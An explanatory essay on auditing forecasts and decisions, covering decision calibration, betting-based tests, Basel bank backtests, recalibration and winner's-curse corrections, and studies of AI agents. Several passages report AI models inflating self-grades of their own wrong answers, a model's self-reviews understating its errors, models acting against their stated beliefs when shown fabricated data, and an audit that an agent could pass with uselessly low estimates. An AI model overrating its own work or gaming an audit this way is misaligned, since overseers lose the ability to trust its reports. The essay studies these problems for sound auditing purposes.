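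A doctor whose model forecasts ten diseases may have only two options, to treat or to wait. Decision calibration, which Zhao and colleagues introduced, requires the forecasts to be right only on average across the patients who receive each action. She can compare the predicted and actual frequency of each disease among the patients her decision rule would treat, then do the same for the rest. This takes 20 comparisons, and the number of patients she needs for each depends mainly on how small a gap she wants to detect.

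If the forecasts pass these comparisons, her utility estimates are also right on average. Among the patients she treats, the forecasts give the correct average frequency of every disease, so they also give the correct average utility of treating and of waiting. Treating had the higher estimate for each of those patients, so waiting with all of them would have been no better. Decision calibration also helps the plug-in rule work well when the model is wrong in other ways.

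Full calibration would guarantee more than correct averages for each action. Suppose Hu and Wu's agent carries its umbrella when the forecast chance of rain is 60% or 80%. The two forecasts are equally common, but it rains on 40% of days with the first and 100% of days with the second. The forecasts and the actual frequencies both average 70%, so the agent correctly expects to be right 70% of the time. But it would be right 80% of the time if it left the umbrella at home on days with the 60% forecast. Checking the average for each action doesn't reveal this possible improvement.

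Zhao and colleagues apply the condition to many possible decision-makers at once, because a company that sells forecasts rarely knows its customers' utilities. If each customer has a limited number of options, the data needed to correct the forecasts with their method grows only polynomially with the number of options and outcomes. In tests on models that classify skin lesions and everyday images, the method led to better decisions than earlier correction methods, and to better estimates of the losses from those decisions.

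The check can still require many cases if utility depends on the outcome in a complicated way, as it does for an investor who especially fears large losses. Tang, Wu and colleagues (2025) report in *Dimension-Free Decision Calibration for Nonlinear Loss Functions* that if describing this dependence takes m features of the outcome, the number of cases an auditor needs grows at least as fast as √m. The difficulty arises because the agent switches abruptly from one option to another as its estimates change. If the agent instead chooses at random, with probabilities that change smoothly with its estimates, the number of cases no longer depends on m, but the agent sometimes takes an option that it considers slightly worse.

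### What calibration leaves out

A forecaster who gives the overall frequency of rain as the forecast every day would pass every audit described so far, so an agent choosing between forecasters also has to compare how well it does when using each one.

Calibration is also weak evidence that a forecast is accurate for individual cases. Suppose a forecast gives each of 1,000 patients a 10% risk of a disease, and 100 of them develop it. The forecast is calibrated, but 50 of the 1,000 might share a medical history that gives them a 48% risk, while the other 950 have a risk of 8%. Gopalan and Hu describe a stronger condition, multicalibration, which requires forecasts to be calibrated within each of many chosen groups but doesn't guarantee calibration within groups that nobody thought to include.

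The same example shows how calibration can fail when the population changes. If a clinic opens near a community where half the patients have that medical history, 28% of the people given a 10% forecast will develop the disease, even though neither the disease nor the model has changed. The clinic could correct the forecast by reweighting the two groups. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026) notes that such reweighting works only if the risk for each kind of patient stays the same and the old data include every kind of patient in the new population.

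Correcting forecasts in advance may not help with conditions that the correction data didn't include. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tested this on models that classify satellite images. After the researchers recalibrated one model on clear images, its calibration error under heavy cloud was 0.403, compared with 0.400 before. Replacing the model's final layer with one designed to express more uncertainty roughly halved its overconfidence under heavy cloud.

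### When decisions don't follow stated beliefs

Both guarantees assume that the agent's choice depends only on its forecast. In *Calibrated Enough to Know, Not Calibrated to Act*, Aggarwal (2026) tested twelve AI models for which this assumption failed. Aggarwal asked each model whether the price of a financial asset would be higher in ten trading days, which is close to a coin flip. The model could answer with a probability, search the web, or decline because the outcome was unpredictable. The price was higher in half of the 40 cases.

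The models answered 6.5% of the time when given only the question, and 54% of the time when also given a professional-looking panel of market indicators. Their stated probabilities hardly moved, with the average distance from 50% rising from 4.7 to 7.7 points.

The indicators in that test were real. In a separate test on 24 cases, Aggarwal compared real panels with fabricated ones. The models answered 24.5% of the time with a short panel, 37.6% with a full panel of real data, and 36.8% with a full panel on which every figure was false, so whether the data were true made almost no difference. Three Claude models accounted for most of the effect. Of the other models, four never answered, although one of those mostly gave unreadable output, and three nearly always answered.

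The models' stated probabilities were poor, but a simple audit comparing only averages would have missed the problem. With the full panel in the first test, the models that answered gave an average probability of 49.1% that prices would rise, and prices rose in 50.6% of those cases. But when the models gave a chance of 55% to 65%, prices rose only 35% of the time, and when they gave 35% to 45%, prices rose 67% of the time. Expected calibration error was 0.079 with five bins but 0.211 with ten, so an auditor's verdict could have depended on the number of bins.

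The panel made the models much more willing to answer, which even a perfect audit of the probabilities would not have shown. To detect this effect, an auditor has to record the agent's actions as well as its stated beliefs, and vary the evidence while keeping the question the same.

It is less clear that the extra answers did any harm. The models had no stated utilities to maximise, and the 54% includes answers very close to 50%, which give a client about as much information as declining to answer. If only probabilities at least 15 points from 50% count as answers, the rate with the full panel is 7.5%. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that decisions can conflict with stated beliefs than that the decisions did harm.

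The models could usually recognise the problem when asked. In another version of the test, they were instructed to say whether the outcome was predictable before choosing what to do. With the full panel, they called it unpredictable 90% of the time and then almost always declined or searched. The instruction cut the rate of answering from 54% to 10%, while an equally long instruction to be thorough and diligent cut it only to 48%.

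## How many outcomes does it take to detect a gap?

Checking every probability in an agent's forecasts can take an enormous number of outcomes, but checking for overestimation takes far fewer because only the average shortfall, the estimated utility minus the utility obtained, matters. The agent records its estimate before each choice and keeps a running sum of the shortfalls. It then tests whether luck alone could have produced so large a sum.

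### The running sum as a fair game

If a planner's estimates are right given what she knows at the time, her next shortfall is zero on average, whatever has happened so far. This holds even if she switches from concerts to weddings, or books more halls after a wet month, as long as her estimates for the new choices are also right. The running total of her shortfalls is then what mathematicians call a martingale. The standard example is a gambler's winnings in a fair game, where changing the stakes in response to earlier results gives no advantage.

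The audit therefore works even when outcomes aren't independent, but the estimates have to use what the planner knows. Suppose wet evenings cluster, and she always puts the chance of rain at 40%, which is right on average over the years but too low after a wet day. One wet month could then produce a large positive sum. That would be good evidence that she ignored the recent weather, but not that she overestimates in the long run.

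Merely unbiased estimates don't meet the condition either, because she picks the highest one, which tends to be an overestimate (the optimizer's curse). Posterior means meet it if her prior and noise figures are right.

### The 5% threshold

Suppose all utilities lie between 0 and 1. Once the planner has made her estimate, the possible shortfalls span a range of width 1. An estimate of 0.8, for example, can lead only to shortfalls between −0.2 and 0.8. Hoeffding's inequality limits the effect of luck using only this range. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas (2020) explain the method behind it in *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting*. To apply the method to shortfalls, let S be their running sum after n decisions, and suppose the estimates are right.

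1. For one shortfall D and any positive number λ, the average of exp(λD − λ²/8) is at most 1. Hoeffding proved this for any quantity that averages zero and has a range of width 1.
2. Multiplying these factors for all n decisions gives exp(λS − nλ²/8). Its average is also at most 1, because each new factor averages at most 1 whatever happened before.
3. A positive quantity that averages at most 1 has at most a 5% chance of reaching 20, since otherwise those cases alone would push its average above 1.
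4. So S has at most a 5% chance of reaching (ln 20)/λ + nλ/8. The choice of λ that makes this threshold lowest is √(8 ln 20 / n), and the threshold is then √(n ln 20 / 2).

An average shortfall of g passes the 5% threshold once the number of decisions, n, reaches (ln 20)/(2g²). For a shortfall of 0.05, that takes about 600 decisions.

But 600 decisions are not enough to detect a gap of 0.05 reliably. If the planner's estimates really are 0.05 too high on average, her average shortfall over 600 decisions will be below the 0.05 threshold about half the time, and she will miss the gap. She needs a record long enough to bring the threshold well below 0.05. Applying the same inequality to the chance of a miss gives the last column of this table.

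| Gap | Decisions for an observed gap of this size to pass the threshold | Decisions for at least an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of this size |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 38 | 113 |
| 0.10 | 150 | 450 |
| 0.05 | 600 | 1,800 |
| 0.01 | 15,000 | 45,000 |

The first row corresponds to the concert planner's 20-point error on a scale of 0 to 100. Detecting a gap half as large takes four times as many decisions.

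These figures are cautious because Hoeffding's inequality allows for the most variable outcomes possible. If the luck has a standard deviation of 0.2, an average shortfall of 0.05 crosses the threshold after about 43 decisions under the usual normal approximation. But the planner would have to know how variable her luck is or estimate it from the same record. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas developed methods that adapt to the variability in the data and keep the guarantee.

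### Checking after every outcome

The 5% false-alarm rate applies to one test at a sample size chosen in advance. A planner who tests repeatedly and stops at the first alarm has a higher chance of a false alarm.

Suppose a planner correctly estimates that each concert has a 50% chance of success. If she sounds the alarm when the first five all fail, her chance of a false alarm is 3.1%. If she waits for eight concerts and sounds it when at least seven fail, the chance is 3.5%. If she applies both rules, the chance is 13 in 256, or 5.1%. If she used Hoeffding's threshold and kept checking forever, she would be certain to get a false alarm, because the running sum of a fair game like this one eventually exceeds any fixed multiple of √n.

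The remedy is to fix λ in advance instead of choosing the best value for each n. The mathematician Jean Ville proved in 1939 that the quantity in step 3 then has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. No step increases the quantity on average, so even if we stop as soon as it reaches 20, its average when we stop is still at most 1. It therefore can't reach 20 more than one time in twenty.

With λ = 0.2, the planner raises an alarm as soon as her running sum reaches 15 + 0.025n. After 600 decisions this threshold is 30, an average shortfall of 0.05 per decision, the same as in the single test. At other times the threshold is stricter than that of a single test planned for that moment. After 100 decisions, for example, it requires an average shortfall of 0.175, compared with 0.122 for the single test. In return, she can check the sum whenever she likes. If her estimates are always 0.05 too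 high, the sum grows faster than the threshold by an average of 0.025 per decision, so the alarm comes after about 600 decisions on average. If they are always 0.10 too high, it comes after about 200.

The same line gives her a running lower limit on her error, which is her average shortfall so far minus 0.025 minus 15/n. If that average is 0.08 after 1,000 decisions, she can conclude that her estimates have been at least 0.04 too high on average. The chance that the limit is ever wrong is at most 5%. Statisticians call a series of limits or intervals with this property a confidence sequence. With a fixed λ, the limit stays at least 0.025 below the observed average, so Waudby-Smith and Ramdas recommend reducing λ as the record grows, which shrinks the interval's width towards zero.

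### Betting against the estimates

The planner can run a similar test as a bet. She starts with one unit of imaginary money and bets that outcomes will fall short of her estimates:

new wealth = old wealth × (1 + λ × shortfall)

Here λ is the size of the bet, which she sets before she knows the outcome. If her estimates are right, no betting strategy makes money on average, and her wealth has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. Suppose she sets λ to 1 and plans six concerts, scoring each one 1 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails.

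| Concert | Estimate | Utility | Shortfall | Running sum | Wealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1 × 1.8 = 1.80 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 1 | −0.2 | 0.6 | 1.80 × 0.8 = 1.44 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 | 1.5 | 1.44 × 1.9 = 2.74 |
| 4 | 0.7 | 1 | −0.3 | 1.2 | 2.74 × 0.7 = 1.92 |
| 5 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 | 2.0 | 1.92 × 1.8 = 3.45 |
| 6 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 | 2.6 | 3.45 × 1.6 = 5.52 |

If her estimates were right, her wealth would have at most a 1 in 5.52 chance, or 18%, of ever reaching 5.52. This is some evidence against her estimates, but well short of the threshold. She can keep adding outcomes without correcting for having already looked at the results, and three more failures at an estimate of 0.8 would take her wealth to 32.

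Wealth in such a game is an e-process. *On E-Backtesting* (Oestmann and Dickhaus, 2026) defines an e-process as a sequence of non-negative numbers whose expected value is at most 1 whenever the auditor decides to stop, if the hypothesis under test is true.

The speed of the test depends on the size of the bet. In the original example, the planner estimates the open-air concert's expected utility at 0.8, but it rains on 40% of evenings. The best bet is λ = 1.25, which doubles her wealth on a wet evening and reduces it by a quarter on a dry one. With this bet, the logarithm of her wealth grows by an average of 0.105 per concert, which equals the Kullback–Leibler divergence between her forecast and the truth. At that rate, her wealth reaches 20 after about 29 concerts. With λ = 5, the first dry evening would leave her with nothing and end the test.

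A threshold of 20 can be stricter than necessary. The statistician Glenn Shafer suggested 3.5 as an approximate 5% threshold. When Oestmann and Dickhaus simulated 1,000 days of correct risk forecasts for a bank, wealth exceeded 3.5 in 3.7% of runs and 20 in 0.16%. But Ville's inequality guarantees only that the chance of reaching 3.5 is at most 29%, so an error rate near 5% at the lower threshold depends on conditions resembling the simulation.

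### Errors that cancel

A planner who overestimates outdoor concerts by 0.10 and underestimates indoor ones by 0.10 will have an average shortfall of zero if she holds equal numbers of each. To find the errors, she has to keep a separate sum for each kind and test for underestimation as well.

Testing more groups makes a false alarm more likely. If she tests 20 separate groups at the 5% level and all her estimates are right, the chance of at least one false alarm could be as high as 64%. She can bring this back to 5% by testing each group at 0.25%. A shortfall of 0.05 in one group then passes the threshold after 1,200 decisions instead of 600. With 1,000 groups it would take about 2,000, so the number of decisions needed per group rises slowly as she adds groups. The total rises much faster because each group needs its own record. Twenty equal groups would need 24,000 decisions, or fewer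 if the groups overlap, as "outdoor" and "July" do.

She also has to define the groups by what she knew when she chose. If she sorts outdoor concerts by whether it rained, the wet group will show a large shortfall even if her estimates are perfect. Searching the finished record for a bad group can also turn up a large shortfall when her estimates are perfect, because she has in effect tested every group she might have noticed.

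### Late, missing and self-graded outcomes

Suppose the planner books ten outdoor concerts for the same weekend. One storm can ruin them all, and she can't use the first result to adjust her estimate for the second. The simplest solution is to average the ten shortfalls and count the weekend as one outcome, but then a record of 600 outcomes takes 600 weekends. Early results can also be unrepresentative. If building projects that go well finish sooner, an audit of finished projects will look too favourable, so the auditor should wait for every project begun in a given year to finish.

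When outcomes are missing, the planner can give each one the highest possible utility. If the test still detects a gap, the missing outcomes can't explain it. If it doesn't, she has learned little, because when a tenth of the record is missing, it can shift the average by up to 0.10, twice the 0.05 gap she may be looking for.

A longer record doesn't help if the agent grades its own results too generously. In the software-repair study by Kaddour and colleagues, Gemini 3 Pro's initial forecasts had a gap of 77 points, but the gap would have appeared to be 22 points if the model's own reviews of the finished repairs had been used as outcomes. An independent grader could regrade a random sample of the results to show how much the agent overrates them.

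### How supervisors audit banks

Banks have to hold capital against possible trading losses, and the international standards of the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision allow some banks to calculate the amount with their own models. A bank benefits if its model understates its risks, because it can then hold less capital, so the standards require an audit called a backtest.

Each day the model forecasts a value-at-risk, which in this test is a loss that the bank should exceed on only one day in 100. A day with a larger loss counts as an exception. Supervisors look at the last 250 trading days, about a year, in which an accurate model averages 2.5 exceptions. The Basel Committee's *Internal models approach*, in the version effective since January 2023, sorts the results into three zones and sets a multiplier for the capital requirement. The Committee's *Guidance on use of the internal models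 approach* gives the probabilities behind the zones. The last column below assumes that losses exceed the model's forecast on 3% of days instead of 1%.

| Exceptions | Zone | Multiplier | Chance that an accurate model has at least this many | Chance that the 3% model has fewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–4 | Green | 1.50 | – | – |
| 5 | Amber | 1.70 | 10.8% | 12.8% |
| 6 | Amber | 1.76 | 4.1% | 23.7% |
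| 7 | Amber | 1.83 | 1.4% | 37.5% |
| 8 | Amber | 1.88 | 0.4% | 52.4% |
| 9 | Amber | 1.92 | 0.1% | 66.3% |
| 10 or more | Red | 2.00 | 0.03% | 77.9% |

The Committee rejected a single threshold because none keeps both kinds of error low. A threshold of five exceptions would reject too many accurate models, while a threshold of ten would accept most models with a true exception rate of 3%. A model with a true rate of 2% stays in the green zone 43.9% of the time. Telling a 2% rate from a 1% rate with a 5% chance of error each way would take six or seven years of daily results.

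The increases in the multiplier are meant to bring the model back to its stated standard. Five exceptions in 250 days suggest that the model's figure is the loss exceeded on 2% of days, not 1%. If losses follow a normal distribution, the loss exceeded on 1% of days is about 1.13 times as large, so the multiplier rises from 1.50 to 1.50 × 1.13, or about 1.70. In the red zone, the supervisor may also forbid the bank to use its model.

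Supervisors repeat the test every year, which raises the chance of a false alarm here too. A bank with an accurate model has a 68% chance of entering the amber zone in at least one of ten separate years, and a higher chance if supervisors check a rolling window more often. These false alarms are easier to tolerate because an amber result leads to a modest capital increase and a conversation.

Under the rules, a day also counts as an exception if the bank can't produce the result or the forecast, which discourages it from withholding unfavorable data. The bank counts exceptions once using its actual profit or loss and once using what it would have made or lost if it had kept the previous evening's holdings unchanged. The second count leaves out trading during the day, which could add losses that the model wasn't meant to predict. The bank reports the larger of the two counts.

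The Committee also requires tests of individual trading desks, because good forecasts at one desk can hide bad ones at another. A desk loses the right to use the model if it has more than 12 exceptions in a year at the 1% level, or more than 30 at the 2.5% level. A desk with an accurate model would exceed the first limit in about two years out of a million. But a desk whose losses exceed the 1% forecast on 5% of days would stay within that limit in about half of all years.

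The bank calculates all these profits and losses itself, using the pricing models behind its reported results. In a further test, it compares each desk's results with those its risk model would have produced from the same day's market movements. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/... amending Regulation (EU) No 575/2013* (2026) limits this test to monitoring until the end of 2029, because desks have failed it for reasons that may be unrelated to the model's quality. According to the regulation's explanatory notes, Canada and Japan have implemented the revised Basel rules. The European Union is due to apply them from January 2027, Britain is expected to allow internal models under them from 2028, and the United States has given no starting date.

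Counting exceptions ignores their size, so a loss just above the forecast counts the same as one ten times larger. The newer Basel rules base capital on expected shortfall, which is the average loss on the worst days, and researchers have developed betting tests for it. In these tests, the auditor's wealth rises when losses beyond the value-at-risk are larger than the bank's figures imply. *E-Backtesting Expected Shortfall without Value-at-Risk Forecasts under Time-series Models* (2026) extends the method to banks that don't report a value-at-risk, though evidence then accumulates more slowly. *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024) points out that a bank can pass these tests by deliberately overstating its risk. For a regulator, this rewards prudence, since the bank then holds more capital. But in an ordinary audit for overestimation, an agent could pass the same way by giving uselessly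 low estimates.

Oestmann and Dickhaus simulated how long such a test takes. If losses are normally distributed and the bank reports half the true risk, a test with a threshold of 20 has an 80% chance of detecting the understatement within 84 trading days. If the bank reports 90% of the true risk, reaching the same chance takes 2,861 days, more than 11 years. Only about 50 of those days would have losses beyond the reported value-at-risk, and the rest provide almost no information about the size of the worst losses. When extreme losses were more common than under a normal distribution, 6,000 days, about 24 years of trading, were too few for an 80% chance of detecting the 10% understatement.

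## How should estimates be corrected once a gap is found?

The simplest correction is to subtract the average shortfall from every estimate. This makes the chosen option's estimate right on average, but it doesn't change the ranking, so the agent keeps choosing the same option. The concert planner, for example, puts the chance of rain at 20% when it is really 40%. After many open-air concerts, she knows her results average 20 points below her estimates.

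| | Open air | Marquee | Hall | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original estimates | 80 | 74 | 55 | Open air |
| After subtracting 20 from each | 60 | 54 | 35 | Open air |
| After correcting the chance of rain to 40% | 60 | 68 | 55 | Marquee |

The estimates in the last row equal the true expected utilities. Subtracting 20 from every estimate removes the planner's shortfall, but she still loses 8 points per concert by not choosing the marquee. Correcting the chance of rain lowers the three estimates by 20, 6 and 0 points, and the choice improves because the amounts differ.

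The planner can find the cause of her error because she sees the weather wherever she holds the concert. An agent that can't find the cause has to work out a correction from its results.

### Recalibrating on past outcomes

Suppose an organiser has forecast the chance of selling out for 50 events, ten at each of five levels.

| Forecast | 50% | 60% | 70% | 80% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Events that sold out | 3 of 10 | 5 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
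| Recalibrated forecast | 30% | 45% | 45% | 60% | 80% |

The last row comes from isotonic regression, which finds the corrected probabilities with the smallest total squared error, provided that a higher forecast never gets a lower corrected probability. Here the observed frequencies rise with the forecast, except that they fall from 50% at a forecast of 60% to 40% at a forecast of 70%. The method pools the 20 events with these two forecasts and corrects both forecasts to the combined frequency, 9 in 20.

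Recalibration can change a choice between options with different payoffs. Suppose a sell-out is worth 100 points at a large venue and 60 at a small one, and anything less is worth nothing. If the forecast chances of selling out are 60% and 90%, the large venue has an expected value of 60 and the small one 54. If recalibration lowers those chances to 45% and 80%, the expected values become 45 and 48, so the organiser should choose the small venue. But recalibration can't reverse the order of two probabilities, so it can't help her pick the likelier of two sell-outs.

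The method assumes that forecasts of 70% will come true as often in future as they did in the past. If the organiser is overconfident about festivals and too cautious about recitals, a single correction will mix the two errors. Ten events per level is also a very small sample, since luck alone can easily shift each frequency by 15 percentage points.

An agent with no track record of its own can use reference-class forecasting, which adjusts a new estimate by how similar projects turned out. Suppose the forecast benefits per dollar spent are $2.40 for a railway and $1.80 for a road. Flyvbjerg and Bester found the average cost overrun and benefit shortfall for each type of project. Adjusting for these lowers the estimates to about $1.13 for the railway and $1.39 for the road, so the road is the better investment.

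Every railway gets the same percentage correction, so this method can't show which of two railways is better. Someone also has to decide whether a city tram belongs with the railways. The averages describe only projects that someone chose to build, so they already include the optimizer's curse. An analyst who applies them and then shrinks the estimate towards a prior mean may correct for the curse twice.

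### Correcting for having won

For a single decision with no track record and no reference class, an analyst can still correct the top-ranked option's estimate by using its lead over the other options. In *Inference on Winners*, Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey (2024) developed a way to do this without a prior.

Suppose a city tests several training programmes. Each estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 10, and the two highest estimates are 80 and 75. The city would have picked the winner only if its estimate was above 75, so the analyst should consider only the part of the bell curve above 75. The corrected estimate is the true value that would put 80 exactly in the middle of that part:

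P(estimate above 80) = ½ × P(estimate above 75)

The size of the correction depends on the runner-up.

| Runner-up's estimate | Corrected estimate for the winner |
|---|---|
| 60 | 79.7 |
| 70 | 76.9 |
| 75 | 69.3 |
| 78 | 47.0 |

Among the cases in which a given programme wins, the corrected estimate is too high half the time and too low half the time, whatever the true values are. This requires the original estimates to be unbiased, with roughly normal errors of known size, so the method doesn't correct for a misspecified model.

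The last row shows the method's main weakness. An estimate barely above the cutoff suggests a low true value but gives little information about how low, so the corrected estimate is very uncertain. The corrected estimate is also no reason to switch to the runner-up, because the method takes the choice as given and estimates only the winner's value. The city can use it to decide whether the winner is worth funding at all.

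Andrews and colleagues recommend a hybrid method for most purposes. It first calculates a wide interval that allows for any option having won, then applies the correction assuming the true value lies inside that interval. This prevents extreme results, but the guarantee then holds only on average over all possible winners.

Both methods were tested on data from JOBSTART, an American trial of job training for high-school dropouts at 13 sites. At the most successful site, in San Jose, participants earned over $6,500 more than the control group in two years. The government then tried the programme at 12 other sites, where participants earned an estimated $1,135 less than the control group. In simulations based on the trial, the winning site's estimate was too high almost 90% of the time. But San Jose's lead in the actual trial was so large that neither correction changed its estimate by more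 than $3, so the winner's curse can't explain the failure elsewhere. This conclusion relies on estimated standard errors for each site, because the trial's report didn't give them and they had to be worked out from its other results.

The corrections mattered more for estimates of the benefit of moving poor families to the most promising neighbourhoods in 50 American urban areas. The usual estimate was that children would end up 12.25 percentile points higher in the income distribution. The hybrid method gave 10.27 points, with 95% confidence intervals averaging 3.58 points wide, and the fully conditional method gave 8.19, with intervals averaging 21.46 points wide. Bayesian intervals based on a normal prior did badly in some simulations, containing the true value only 1% of the time in one urban area.

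Choosing the winner partly at random can make the intervals narrower, because a small lead then matters less. In a simulated example in *Flexible Inference for Winners with Conditional Validity* (Bakshi, Gao and colleagues, 2026), the intervals were about a sixth as wide as those from an established conditional method, with almost no loss in the quality of the selected options. *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse* (2024) avoids random selection because there is still some loss.

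### Correcting decisions fitted to data

Sometimes an agent has no short list of options and chooses whatever number would have done best in the past. Suppose a planner decides how many chairs to put out for a concert, and her loss is the square of the difference between the number of chairs and the number of people. Attendance varies with a standard deviation of 10, and she has figures for 20 concerts. If she puts out as many chairs as the average attendance, her loss will average about 95 on those 20 concerts but 105 on new ones, because she fitted the number to the old ones. With a variance of σ² and n past concerts, the gap between the two averages is 2σ²/n.

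She could instead choose a separate number for each of five types of concert, using four past concerts of each type. If attendance doesn't really depend on the type, her loss will average 75 on the past concerts and 125 on new ones. The five numbers look better than the single number on past concerts but do worse on new ones. Adding the expected gap to each past loss, 10 for the single number and 50 for the five, ranks the two options correctly.

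*Optimizer's Information Criterion* (Iyengar, Lam and Wang, 2023) generalises this correction to many kinds of decision rule. Iyengar, Lam and Wang model their criterion on the Akaike information criterion, which statisticians use to compare models with different numbers of parameters. Their criterion uses a formula to estimate how much of a decision's apparent performance comes from fitting it to the data.

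The usual alternative is cross-validation, which repeatedly sets aside some of the data, makes the decision with the rest and scores it on the part set aside. With five parts, each decision uses only 80% of the data, so it tends to do worse than the final decision, which uses all the data. Setting aside one observation at a time largely avoids this, but the agent has to solve the decision problem again for every observation. In a test with 40 assets and 100 past observations, Iyengar and colleagues compared ways of choosing how strongly a portfolio should guard against errors in the data. Their criterion identified the best setting, while the uncorrected figures overestimated performance and five-part cross-validation underestimated it.

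The criterion requires the analyst to know the cost function and how the decision depends on the data. It also assumes that the past observations are independent and that new cases will come from the same process.

### Why the audit has to start again

Correcting an estimate changes which option the agent chooses next, and so which errors it encounters. Suppose four halls are each worth 50, and a planner estimates them at 70, 65, 60 and 45. She books the first hall, learns its true value and corrects that estimate. The second hall now ranks highest, so she books it next and finds it is worth 15 less than she estimated. She then books the third, which is worth 10 less than she estimated. Every correction is accurate, but the first two each lead her to another overestimated hall.

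Testing a correction on the cases used to fit it proves little. Subtracting the average shortfall from those estimates makes their average error zero, even if the shortfall was luck. The agent needs to audit the corrected estimates on new cases. Other people may also react to the correction. If officials start halving the promised benefits of railways, promoters have a reason to promise twice as much.

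Correcting too early can make estimates worse. The concert planner's error is 20 points, but luck has a standard deviation of 49 points per concert. If she subtracts the average shortfall after n concerts, the remaining squared error averages 2,400/n, compared with 400 if she does nothing. With fewer than six concerts, the correction adds more error on average than it removes.

### Lessons from chance failures

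AI agents can make the same mistake when they write themselves lessons after each task and read them before the next. *Lessons from Luck* (Nakayashiki, 2026) measured how often a lesson from a chance failure leads an agent to abandon a good choice.

In each of the experiment's 256 synthetic worlds, an agent had to repeat a routine task, such as sending invoices, with one of two tools that cost the same. In a log of each tool's last 180 to 365 runs, the better tool succeeded 80–93% of the time and the worse one 50–70%. Nakayashiki scripted a previous run in which an agent used one of the tools and either succeeded or hit a temporary error. A model wrote a lesson from that run, using instructions from ReasoningBank, an existing memory system for agents. A fresh session of the same model then received the log, the previous result and one saved note, and named the tool it would use first.

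In a sample world, the better tool had succeeded in 202 of 240 runs and the worse one in 145 of 240. One more failure by the better tool should hardly matter, because it would lower that tool's success rate only from 84.2% to 83.8%, still far above the other's 60.4%.

Nakayashiki collected 90,084 answers from 11 endpoints, each a model served by one provider. After the better tool failed by chance, models given a lesson written from that failure named the worse tool in 11.6% of runs. The rate was 0.4% when they were instead given either an irrelevant note or a lesson written from a success. The failure lesson had this effect only in combination with the reported failure. When the previous run had succeeded, models given the same lesson named the worse tool in 0.2% of runs.

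Nakayashiki also tried two changes to the instructions for writing lessons. The first told the model to judge the decision only by what was known beforehand. The second used the same instruction after successes and failures, and let the model say nothing needed to change. The table shows how often each model named the worse tool after the better one failed by chance.

| Model | Original instructions | Told to judge the decision | Same instruction for both outcomes | Irrelevant note |
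|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 39.1% | 33.1% | 6.6% | 4.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 27.7% | 16.0% | 3.1% | 0% |
| Mistral Large 4 | 16.9% | 18.4% | 15.2% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 12.5% | 0% | 0.4% | 0% |
| Kimi K3 | 12.5% | 10.5% | 0.4% | 0% |
| Grok 4.7 | 10.5% | 2.0% | 6.3% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 5.1% | 2.0% | 1.6% | 0% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 3.1% | 0.4% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
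| Average of all 11 | 11.6% | 7.5% | 3.1% | 0.4% |

Each model read its own lessons, so the differences could come from how it wrote them or how it used them. One of Qwen's lessons was to switch to the other tool if the first failed during a run, but the fresh session applied this to the start of the next run. Claude Opus 5.5 wrote in one lesson that "one failure is expected variance (roughly 1 in 8 runs)".

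Some choices of the worse tool are defensible. In the half of the worlds where the log included a statement that failures were independent, the lesson raised the rate by only about 4 percentage points. In the other half it raised the rate by about 18 points, but there it was reasonable to suspect that the fault was still present.

Lucky successes did little harm. After the worse tool happened to succeed, models named it again in 0.4% of runs with the lesson, compared with 0.3% with an irrelevant note. Nakayashiki suggests that ReasoningBank's instructions may explain the difference, because after a failure they prompt the model to explain why the run failed and how to prevent it, which assumes there was a mistake. The experiment didn't test this explanation directly. It also included no failures that signalled a lasting fault, so the altered instructions might stop an agent from learning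 when a tool really has broken.

### Agents that grade their own memories

In Nakayashiki's experiment, the agent had information on whether the run had succeeded. Often an agent has no information on whether its answer was right, so it grades the answer itself and stores the grade for later use. *Memory Reward Inflation in Self-Improving LLM Agents* (Asadolahi, Amini and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Haiku 4.5 marked 31% of its wrong answers to factual questions as correct, GPT-5.4 marked 41%, and GPT-5.4-mini marked 54%.

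Recalibrating the grades can't separate a right answer from a wrong one with the same grade, because any formula based only on the grade treats them alike. Using a second model's grades to correct the first's helped little, because the two models' errors tended to coincide. The correlation between Haiku's stored grades and the truth was 0.22. It rose to 0.32 after a correction based on GPT-5.4's grades, and to 0.81 after one that checked answers against retrieved documents.

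Inflated grades also compound, because an agent that trusts wrong memories makes more mistakes and then stores some of them as successes. Asadolahi and colleagues measured this in an agent that writes database queries. Its error rate would be 32% with no wrong memories, and it rises by 0.38 percentage points for each percentage point of trusted memories that are wrong. The agent marks 76% of its wrong answers and 90% of its right ones as correct. If wrong memories did not cause further mistakes, 28% of its trusted memories would be wrong. With that effect included, the model predicts that the share will settle at 45%, and the observed share was 42%.

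The remedy was to downgrade memories that showed signs of error, such as a query that crashed, returned nothing, or searched for a name that wasn't in the question. On 1,534 test questions, the agent answered 52.4% correctly without memory, 54.0% with self-graded memories, and 56.9% when the memories with signs of error were downgraded.

### Training confidence, and moving a correction to another agent

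Where outcomes are available, developers can train an agent to state better probabilities. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, had a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, attempt simulated household tasks and state at every step its chance c of eventually succeeding. Each statement earned a reward of 1 − (c − Y)², where Y is 1 if the attempt succeeded and 0 if it failed. If the true chance is p, the average reward is

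1 − p(1 − p) − (c − p)²

which is highest when c equals p.

Training cut the agent's expected calibration error from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12, depending on the version of the reward. Much of this drop came from the agent learning that it usually fails, as its average confidence fell from 47.5% to between 8% and 16%. Among the tenth of early steps at which the agent was most confident, the share belonging to successful attempts rose from 49% to 56–66%, which is better evidence of improvement.

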